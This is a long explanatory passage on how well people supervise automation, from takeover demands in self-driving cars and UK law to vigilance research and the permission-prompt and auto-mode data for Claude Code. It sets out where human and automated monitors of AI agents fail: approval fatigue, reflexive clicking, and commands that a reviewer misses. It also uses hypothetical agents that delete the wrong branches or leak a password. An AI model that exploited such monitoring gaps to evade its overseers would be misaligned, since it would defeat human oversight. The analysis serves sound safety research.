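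The conclusion is partly built into the model, since *b* represents an ability that level 3 does not guarantee. On a bridge with no hard shoulder, the car's own fallback may be little better than having nobody in control, in which case the advantage would shrink towards zero. Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that drivers respond equally often under all three designs, though drivers might respond less often if they know the car will stop itself. But the main attraction of the car that keeps control is that the case for it doesn't depend on drivers being conscientious. With the same invented figures, it would still score 0.9 if only half of them took over.

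They also considered a car that brakes gently when it asks for help. This gives the driver more time and may reduce panic, so more drivers should take over. Gentle braking improves the design in which the automation disengages whether or not the driver has taken over. In a car that can reach safety alone, it helps if drivers handle emergencies better than the automation, but does harm if they are worse, because more of them take over.

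Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that a level was missing between 3 and 4, for a car that relies on its driver to respond but does what it can if the driver doesn't. The gap is narrower than they suggest, because the 2016 standard already lets a level 4 car ask its user to intervene, provided it can reach safety without an answer. The remaining case is a car that can usually, but not always, manage alone, which Wendling placed in level 3. She told Brooke and Visnic that a level 3 car may sometimes pull over by itself but isn't guaranteed to, so the standard permits the safer design without requiring it.

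An agent faces a similar problem when it asks for help and the user is away. Stopping is usually much safer for an agent than for a car in traffic, but it isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving branches from one server to another could leave both servers in an unintended state. Making the user the fallback doesn't settle what the agent should do until the user responds.

### Britain's monitoring test

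British law had to decide when a person in the driving seat may stop watching, because it would be unfair to prosecute someone for missing a hazard when they had permission to look away. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), two official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, recommended a test based on monitoring. A feature would count as self-driving only if it could drive safely and legally even when no individual was monitoring the driving environment, the vehicle or the way it drives. SAE International lists these three kinds of monitoring and a fourth, monitoring the user, which concerns the person's fitness. The Commissions left the person responsible for that.

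They also adopted the fire-alarm distinction. A self-driving car could still require its user to respond to a "transition demand", their term for a request to take over, but only under certain conditions. The demand must alert the user through several senses, including touch, partly because hearing loss affects about one person in six in the United Kingdom. It must give the user enough time to understand the situation on the road. If the user does not respond, the car must not simply disengage but must reduce the danger, at the least by coming to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

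The Law Commissions found no agreed figure in the research for how much warning a person needs before taking over a moving car, and they left the matter to the authority that would approve each vehicle. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, but some of the people the Commissions consulted doubted that taking over could be safe without a much longer warning.

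The Commissions asked less of the user than SAE International does at level 3. Under the SAE standard, the user is expected to notice a tyre blow-out and steer to the roadside. The Commissions pointed out that even fully attentive drivers often handle blow-outs badly, and that 612 people died in incidents involving blow-outs in the United States in 2019. They also rejected a German rule that drivers must take over when "obvious circumstances" require it, and French and Australian provisions under which users are expected to respond to emergency vehicles. Someone absorbed in a film may not notice a road sign, or hear a siren over loud music.

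Their broader objection applies to agents too. A list of events for the user to notice may be based on what the automation can't do rather than what a distracted person can notice. If an agent's designers know that it confuses its own branches with other people's, they can easily tell users to "watch for shared branches". That instruction would give users a duty to watch without making shared branches any easier to see.

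The resulting test falls between levels 3 and 4. The user need not notice vehicle faults, so the car must do more than at level 3, but its safety case can still rely on the user to respond to a clear and timely demand, which level 4 does not allow.

Under the Commissions' scheme, the person in the driving seat would become a "user-in-charge" while the feature is engaged. This person couldn't be prosecuted for offences arising from the driving itself, such as speeding or running a red light. A regulator would instead take the matter up with the company that put the vehicle forward for approval. The user-in-charge would still be responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts, and would not be allowed to sleep.

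The user's immunity ends when the time for taking over runs out, whether or not the user has taken control. A user who missed the demand to take over could therefore be legally responsible, for a short time, for a car that is bringing itself to a stop. The Commissions proposed a specific defence for cases in which the automation caused the problem. Under their scheme, though, a legal category can still make someone answerable for driving that no person is doing.

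Parliament adopted much of this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under section 47, the user-in-charge is not liable for the manner of driving, subject to the exceptions in section 48. Under section 49, the user is liable as a driver in other respects. Anyone who relies on the immunity in a criminal case bears the burden of proof under section 51.

Section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines when a vehicle travels "autonomously", and the law firm SHMA quotes the definition in full in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The vehicle's equipment, not an individual, must be controlling it, and no individual may be monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings ["with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle"]. The definition therefore depends on both who acts and who watches.

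The words about immediate intervention in section 1 of the Act exclude some kinds of watching. They fit a distinction that several developers drew during the Commissions' consultation, between a remote worker who watches in order to take over in an emergency and one who waits for alerts and helps the car with difficult decisions. In the branch cleanup, an engineer who watches the deletions, ready to press Escape, would be monitoring, but a manager who reads the log the next morning would not.

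Under a 2018 British statute, the test was whether a vehicle *needed* monitoring, while the 2024 definition depends on whether someone *is* monitoring it. Read literally, the newer wording means that a self-driving car stops travelling autonomously when an occupant starts watching the road, ready to take the wheel. This probably matters little in practice, because the Act's self-driving test is based on what the vehicle is capable of, and a person's status as user-in-charge depends on whether an approved feature is engaged. As in SAE International's standard, the role is determined by the system's design, not by where the person is looking.

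Most of this law has yet to take effect. Some provisions in Part 1 of the Act, which contains the self-driving test, are still not in force. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects full implementation, including the approval of self-driving vehicles, in the second half of 2027. Until a vehicle is approved, nobody can be its user-in-charge or claim the immunity. Most of the rules on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, but in October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) said such services had yet to launch in the city.

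How to hand control back to a person also remains unresolved. In June 2026, the Department for Transport consulted on draft safety principles that will guide the approval of automated vehicles (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft does not cover the safety of handing control back to a user-in-charge, which the department intends to address elsewhere in the regulations.

### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

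The British scheme lets the person in the driving seat stop watching, whereas airlines made watching the main duty of a second person. An airliner normally has two pilots, and at any given time one of them is responsible for the flight path. The industry used to call the other the "pilot not flying", which described only what that pilot was not doing.

In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted the term "pilot monitoring" in its guidance on standard cockpit procedures. The agency reasoned that a pilot's title should describe what the pilot does, and that accident data, research on crews and pilots' experience all showed how important the second pilot's monitoring was. The pilot monitoring also does other work, such as handling the radio and reading checklists, but must watch the flight path and speak up when something is wrong.

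The title "pilot monitoring" is especially useful when the autopilot is on, because neither pilot is then moving the controls. The two roles still distinguish the pilots, since one manages the autopilot and the other checks both the aircraft and the first pilot. In SAE International's terms, the pilot monitoring watches the automation, the vehicle, the environment and the user. By contrast, few people who oversee an AI agent have a colleague whose job is to check on them.

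Accident investigators had drawn attention to the second pilot's role well before the name changed. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board published a study of 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to which the crew's actions had contributed. It identified 302 errors. In 31 of the accidents (84 per cent), these included failures of "monitoring/challenging", meaning that a crew member did not catch another's error or effectively object to it.

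The captain had been flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, so the person who needed to object was usually the junior pilot. A first officer could see that an approach was going wrong and still hesitate to tell the captain to abandon it. Giving the first officer a new title that makes watching part of the job doesn't by itself make the captain listen. A junior programmer who notices a senior colleague's agent deleting the wrong branches could be in a similar position.

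The way the Board chose its sample helps explain the figure of 84 per cent. The Board studied accidents in which crew errors had played a part, and an error that the second pilot catches in time seldom leads to an accident, so the sample was bound to contain many failures of monitoring and few successes. The study is good evidence that a second pilot can miss an error or stay silent about it, with fatal results, but it can't show how often pilots catch errors on ordinary flights.

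## How well do people watch for rare failures?

Experimenters, unlike accident investigators, can measure how often people catch failures, because they plant the failures and know how many there are. Psychologists have done this since the 1940s with simulated radar screens, cockpit gauges, X-rayed luggage and mammograms. In most of these tasks, as in supervising an AI agent, the watcher sees a long run of things that are fine and has to notice the few that aren't.

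### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay for hours at a time, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. The observers were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Mackworth built a simulated display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved round a dial in single steps and occasionally took a double step, which the subjects had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour of a two-hour session, then declined more slowly.

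People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Across many studies, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. On especially demanding tasks, it could begin within the first few minutes.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging subjects to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company that only tells its users to supervise an agent carefully is relying on a measure that failed in Mackworth's experiments.

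Observers also miss more signals when the harmless events between them come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest between them. An agent that issues forty commands in a few seconds and then pauses for an unpredictable time would combine both conditions. Signals are easier to catch the longer they stay visible, up to about four seconds, so holding a delete command on the screen instead of letting it scroll away should help.

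### Too much work or too little?

Psychologists disagree about why detection declines. Some think watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention (overload), which suggests simplifying the display and shortening the shift. Others think watching is so dull that the mind wanders (underload), which suggests giving the watcher more to do.

People do worse when events come faster, which favours the overload explanation, since a busier display is not obviously more boring. The evidence on complexity is mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Jerison in which people monitored three displays at once and the decline began with the first signal. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although their subjects still missed many signals. Loeb and his colleagues later found that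 extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level. Mackworth's breaks fit both explanations, because a break could restore depleted attention or relieve boredom.

A third account is that watchers learn how rare the signals are. They begin a session expecting too many signals and report freely, then report less as few appear. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies in which Craig found strong support for this idea. If it is right, part of the decline occurs because watchers require more evidence before reporting a signal, not because their attention lapses.

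### How strict should a watcher be?

Signal detection theory separates the ability to recognise a danger from the willingness to report one. It assumes that each agent action gives the watcher an impression of danger. Dangerous actions usually give a stronger impression than safe ones, but the ranges overlap. The watcher sets a threshold, called the criterion, and flags every action above it. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of safe and dangerous actions, measured in standard deviations.

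If an agent performs 1,000 actions, 2 of them dangerous, a watcher who catches 85 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones will, on average, catch 1.7 dangerous actions and raise about 50 false alarms. If the watcher's impressions of safe and dangerous actions follow two normal curves of equal width, these rates put the threshold for flagging an action 1.64 standard deviations above the average safe action and 1.04 below the average dangerous one. The distance between the two averages, *d′*, is therefore 2.68 standard deviations.

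Suppose the same watcher grows tired of false alarms and flags only 0.5 per cent of safe actions. The threshold for flagging rises to 2.58 standard deviations above the average safe action, which is 0.10 below the average dangerous one. The watcher still flags about 54 per cent of dangerous actions.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions wrongly flagged | 5% (about 50) | 0.5% (about 5) |
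| Dangerous actions caught | 85% (1.7 of 2) | 54% (1.1 of 2) |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 3% | About 18% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.68 | 2.68 |

The strict watcher is just as able to tell good from bad. Whether strictness is a mistake depends on how much harm a missed failure does compared with a false alarm. The lenient threshold produces about 45 more false alarms and 0.6 more catches, or roughly 73 false alarms for each extra catch. That might be too many to save a branch that a colleague could restore from a laptop, but it would be well worth it to save a customer database. If a team doesn't say how many false alarms it will tolerate, the watcher has to decide.

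### Do tired watchers see less or report less?

Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these changes explains the vigilance decrement, and *The vigilance decrement* traces the dispute. In 1977 Swets reviewed the first studies to use the theory and found that watchers consistently became stricter over time, while a loss of sensitivity was much less common. But in 1995 See and colleagues reviewed 42 newer studies, covering 138 experimental conditions, and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of those conditions.

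Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses could be an illusion. If watchers already raise almost no false alarms, an experimenter can't detect a further drop. Suppose the strict watcher in the worked example became even stricter and flagged only 0.05 per cent of safe actions. Catches would halve, from 54 to 27 per cent, but the expected number of false alarms over 200 safe actions would fall only from 1 to 0.1, a difference too small to notice in one session. The experimenter would see fewer catches and no apparent change in false alarms, so the watcher would seem to have become worse at recognising danger.

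To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues showed people a stream of words and asked them to pick out four-legged animals. Some people also saw occasional decoys, the names of animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and decoys, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter threshold remained. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older evidence. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani, using a different method, found lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses (moments when the watcher doesn't respond). Another group applied that method to a larger set of data and found lapses instead of lower sensitivity.

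The evidence that watchers adopt a stricter threshold for raising an alarm is therefore stronger than the evidence that their perception dulls. This matters for overseeing agents because a team can counter strictness by telling the watcher that false alarms are welcome, but that won't help during a lapse, when the watcher isn't taking in the agent's commands.

### Missing things because they are rare

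Mackworth's signals disappeared if nobody caught them, whereas a radiologist or a baggage screener can study an image for as long as necessary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes this difference. The same difference exists between watching an agent's commands go by and reading its log afterwards, so a person reading the log might seem to avoid the problem Mackworth found.

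Rare targets are hard to find even without time pressure. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

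One objection was that people pressed "no" too fast out of habit. Letting them correct their last answer removed the effect in some easy searches. It didn't in harder ones, according to Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, so pressing too fast can't be the whole explanation.

The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital study. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 specialist radiologists. The cases were spread over nine months, so that cancers made up only about 1 per cent of what the radiologists saw. Nine months after the last case was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer.

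The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false positive rate was lower in the clinic (20 per cent) than in the laboratory (27 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would work against their result. That's persuasive, although people may also concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. A stricter threshold for reporting cancer doesn't seem to explain the whole difference either. The miss rate was 18 percentage points higher in the clinic,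 but the false positive rate was only 7 points lower, and Chen and Howe conclude from this that sensitivity also fell.

A particular kind of danger can also be rare even when dangers as a group are fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a mobile phone game about airport security. Of the game's 78 forbidden items, 30 each appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent of bags. Players found these items only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, an engineer who often sees an agent choose the wrong branch might reliably catch that error but miss a rare command that publishes a password.

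Some studies don't find the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a search for lesions in which rarity didn't increase misses, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe recent experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying diseased blood cells. Rarity made people less willing to report a target, but only when they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Repeatedly being told that "nothing there" was correct seems to teach people to expect nothing.

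This could be good news for people overseeing agents, who seldom get feedback on each action. The mammogram study is less encouraging, because radiologists often missed the planted cancers even though they weren't told about their misses at the time.

### Trusting a system that usually works

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested how people's opinion of the automation they supervise affects their monitoring of it. In a simple flight simulation with three tasks, 24 adults steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges and corrected malfunctions. The experimenters told the subjects to concentrate on the manual tasks, but warned them that the computer wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

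Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For some subjects the computer always caught 14 of them, for others always 9, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. When the computer missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on and the subject had ten seconds to notice the gauge.

Subjects whose computer alternated between good and poor performance soon caught more than 80 per cent of its misses, while those whose computer performed consistently caught far fewer. Surprisingly, whether the consistent computer was good or poor made no significant difference. Subjects with the poor one overlooked many failures even though there were seven every ten minutes, so rarity can't explain the result. They had apparently formed an opinion of the computer and stopped checking it. Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency, which suggests a fault of character. The subjects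 who monitored better did just as well at steering and fuel management, which counts against the kinder explanation that the others were following instructions to put those manual tasks first.

In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The subjects who were used to a consistent computer improved but never caught up with the others.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. When people had other tasks to do while monitoring an automated system, they detected fewer of its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. This matters for AI agents because people generally delegate work in order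 to do something else, and a user who answers email while an agent runs is dividing their attention as people did when they became complacent in the experiments.

How much the automation does also matters. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues ranked automation by how far it went through four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to perform worse and understand the situation less well. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the branch cleanup, that is the step from an agent that lists old branches to one that decides which to delete. Eighteen experiments are not many, and none involved today's agents, but a user could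 plausibly stop following the details at that step.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that a company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument, the more the system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness decline, so operators are least prepared when their help matters most. A user who has let an agent clean up branches for a year may no longer know which ones the team keeps for repairs.

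Koopman gives a hypothetical driving example in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. A driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at every one, but hardly any driver will be ready if the car stops at 999 in a row and then drives through the next. The example fits the experiments on complacency and on rare targets.

A more reliable agent can be safer overall even if its watcher catches a smaller share of its dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 20 dangerous actions in every 1,000 and the lenient watcher from the earlier example catches 85 per cent, so 3 get through. Developers then cut the number of dangerous actions to 2, and the watcher relaxes to the strict threshold and catches 54 per cent, so about 0.9 get through. The agent is ten times safer, and the whole arrangement is about three times safer. But a small gain in reliability can increase the overall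 danger if it makes the watcher much more trusting. If developers had only halved the number of dangerous actions, to 10, and the watcher had relaxed just as much, 4.6 would get through instead of the original 3.

Mitchell and colleagues believe the irony already applies to AI agents, and cite what they call emerging evidence linking heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and fading skills. For now, the argument that agents weaken their overseers' skills relies heavily on evidence from older automation and other kinds of AI.

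### Does the laboratory exaggerate the problem?

Peter Hancock, who studies human performance, argued in 2013 that psychologists had largely created the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, by forcing people to attend to displays they had no reason to care about. On this view, people who choose what to watch and understand why it matters could do much better.

Some of the evidence supports him. People monitored well when it was their only task, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which several hundred practice trials made detection automatic and prevented the decline. But Mackworth began his research because trained airmen were missing submarines in wartime, which was a real and important task. The decline also isn't limited to bored volunteers. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 2019 comparison in which jumping spiders'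 detection rate fell from about 57 to 40 per cent over three periods of roughly four minutes, while people's fell from about 80 to 70. The spiders were also tested in a laboratory, but their attitude to the experimenter's instructions can't explain their decline.

The radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare, despite their expertise. They were doing their normal jobs, which makes the rarity effect harder to dismiss as a product of the laboratory. The size of the effect is probably different for people monitoring agents, because a mammogram is more ambiguous than a command to erase a database, which someone who understands it may recognise at a glance. Agents' subtler mistakes, such as a deletion pattern that matches one branch too many, are harder to spot, as cancers on a mammogram are.

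### What helps

Planting test items has the most direct support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback increased the detection of rare targets. In that experiment, as Chen and Howe describe it, people searched 1,000 X-rayed bags, 2 per cent of which contained targets. Ten bursts of 40 bags, half of them with targets, kept the miss rate from rising. False alarms increased, so people had mainly become more willing to report a target. Later trials with cytologists, who look for cancerous cells, and with professional baggage screeners found that bursts also improved people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. The benefit fades within a few dozen images.

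Chen and Howe tested whether planting extra targets helps people find rare ones. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe imitated this system with volunteers and simple images, then compared it with one in which a single person read each image and used the time saved to read planted images that always contained a target. The planted images raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 per cent. In the experiment with the more realistic images, people caught more targets with planting but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

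The experiments used a second reader as the comparison, which is a demanding standard. A team with nobody else to watch its agent might still welcome a more lenient watcher. But the workloads matched only in the number of images. In the first experiment, people took about 23 seconds to declare an image empty when the set included planted targets and 13.5 seconds when it didn't.

A planted test also has to resemble the danger. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for rare letters and mixed in known targets with feedback. People missed fewer letters, but mostly because they got better at finding the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the planted letters guided people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. A team that planted only fake branch deletions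 might therefore train its watcher to find deletions but do little to help them notice a leaked password. Varying the tests would help with dangers the team can think of in advance.

The evidence for rotating watchers comes from older research on breaks. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in both detection and speed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them ways to keep up their skills, but they present no trial of rotation with agents. Handing over is harder with an agent than with the clock test, because somebody taking over halfway through a cleanup has to learn what the agent has already deleted and why. Rotation is also unlikely to prevent misses caused by rarity, because a fresh watcher who has learned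 that failures almost never happen will still expect not to see one.

Car makers have tried monitoring the driver's attention. Koopman wants cars that need human supervision to track the driver's eyes, give a warning when attention drifts, drive more cautiously until it returns, and stop safely if it doesn't. Koopman argues that blaming the driver after a crash is no substitute. For AI agents, the equivalent would be software that pauses the work when nobody is looking at the log. People can cheat, and Koopman mentions drivers who hold a phone above the steering wheel so that they seem to be looking at the road. Eye tracking also shows only where someone is looking. The radiologists who missed cancers were presumably looking at the images, so eye tracking can help when a watcher has turned away but not when they have become too strict about what to flag.

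The last remedy is to give the watcher part of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report includes an experiment in which 18 people switched between manual and automated control of one task every ten minutes. Their manual performance didn't suffer after each automated period, which suggests that short periods of automation needn't erode skill. But they supervised the automation poorly, noticing only 25 to 50 per cent of its small deviations, depending on the task. They had other work to do at the time, and the experimenters had avoided encouraging them to actively look for these deviations.

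Activity helps people watch for rare failures only if it involves the thing being watched. Searchers in the low-prevalence experiments had to respond to every image before it would go away, but they still missed rare targets. Clicking "no target" a thousand times did not keep their standards steady, which is a reason to doubt that permission prompts alone will make people watch an agent.

### Giving someone the job of watching

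Suppose two teams each assign an engineer to monitor the branch cleanup. One engineer does nothing else for 20 minutes and has been finding planted deletions all month. The other keeps the agent's log open during a day of ordinary work. A monitoring-based classification would put both arrangements in one category, but the experiments give good reason to expect very different results. Knowing the category is enough to identify the risks, which are drifting attention, rising strictness and trust in a consistent agent. To estimate how serious these risks are, a team also needs to record how long the person watches, what else they are doing and how often real failures occur.

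Planted tests could supply the evidence that monitoring usually lacks. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting test cases as a routine quality check in hospitals, and a team could do the same with harmless imitations of dangerous commands. The results would be rough, since an engineer who caught 35 out of 50 planted commands could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 57 to 83 per cent. They would still be far more informative than a record showing that the log was open.

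Alternatively, a team could use an automated monitor and have a person respond only to its alarms, as in a level 3 car. If the monitor performed like the lenient watcher, it would reduce 1,000 actions to about 52 alarms. Roughly one alarm in thirty would point to a dangerous action, compared with one in five hundred among all the actions. The person would have much less to read and, if the search experiments are any guide, would be less likely to miss a danger among the alarms. But the monitor would let 15 per cent of dangerous actions through without an alarm, and the person would have no reason to look for them.

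## Does approving each action make people watch?

A permission prompt is harder to overlook than the displays in the watching experiments because the agent waits for an answer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. But a user can answer a prompt without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that answering properly requires the user to judge the step as an expert would, remember the agent's plan and earlier actions, and anticipate side effects, all while trying to get their own job done. People may instead stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*.

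### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. Anthropic also tested auto mode's automated reviewer on the same commands.

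The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the remaining counts can be found by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to the reviewer therefore raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point. If the two made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, but they caught 6, which is fewer than chance would easily explain. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, which makes a person less useful as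 a second check.

Blocking rates alone can't show how well reviewers distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones, since a reviewer who refused everything would score 100 per cent. Anthropic published no false-alarm rates with these results, but its usage records show that ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, their sensitivity (*d′*) would be roughly 0.8, far below the 2.68 of the watcher in the earlier worked example. This estimate is rough because it applies ordinary users' refusal rate to the testers. Still, it suggests that the testers weren't simply being strict about what to refuse, and many of them probably didn't read the command.

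### How much of this is fatigue?

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The fall looks like the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring tasks. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The later group may include more people who click through prompts quickly, because they reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

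Even if the fall is taken at face value, fading attention during the session explains only about 4 per cent of the 910 misses. If every tester had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have blocked about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. Most people were already approving dangerous commands near the start.

"Fatigue" is a slightly misleading name for that, unless the testers brought the habit with them, as they may have done after years of clicking through software prompts. The distinction matters because a break could help a tired approver but would do little for someone who never read the prompts in the first place.

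### What the usage records add

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because careful users could also approve nearly everything. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 per cent.

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, so they are evidently willing to say no. But a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and they can usually tell whether they do by reading it. Hardly anyone has such a preference about a single action like listing the files in a folder. The gap between the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans and the 3 per cent rate for individual actions therefore reflects what users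 are asked to approve as well as how closely they read it.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some users in these reports knew the risk and accepted it to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

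Anthropic also compared the harm done under each arrangement, using sessions its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

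These percentages describe flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flag 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 automated ones. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 0.63 manual sessions per 1,000 and 0.72 automated ones, and the ranking would reverse. People who choose auto mode may also give their agents different work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show on its own that the automated reviewer prevents more harm.

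### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action might still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They interrupted about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

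Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, people start monitoring when they stop approving each action, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a scheme based on who approves.

A user who approves each step can correct the agent at the next prompt. Without those prompts, the user has to interrupt the agent to make the same correction, so interruptions would rise even if nobody watched more closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

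Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they mostly watch the direction of the work. In a model's classification of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons, but that could be because dangerous actions are rare. Someone who notices that the agent has misunderstood the request might well also notice that it is about to act on the wrong branches. An interruption is good evidence that someone was watching at that moment, but the other 91 per cent of turns don't show whether anyone was.

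### Developers with their own code at stake

Anthropic was studying its own product and published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default. If it chose the kinds of command that its reviewer is built to block, the reviewer's 89 per cent would overstate its performance. That wouldn't explain why people approved so many clearly dangerous commands. The testers may have done so because they had nothing of their own at risk and were paid to get through a coding task.

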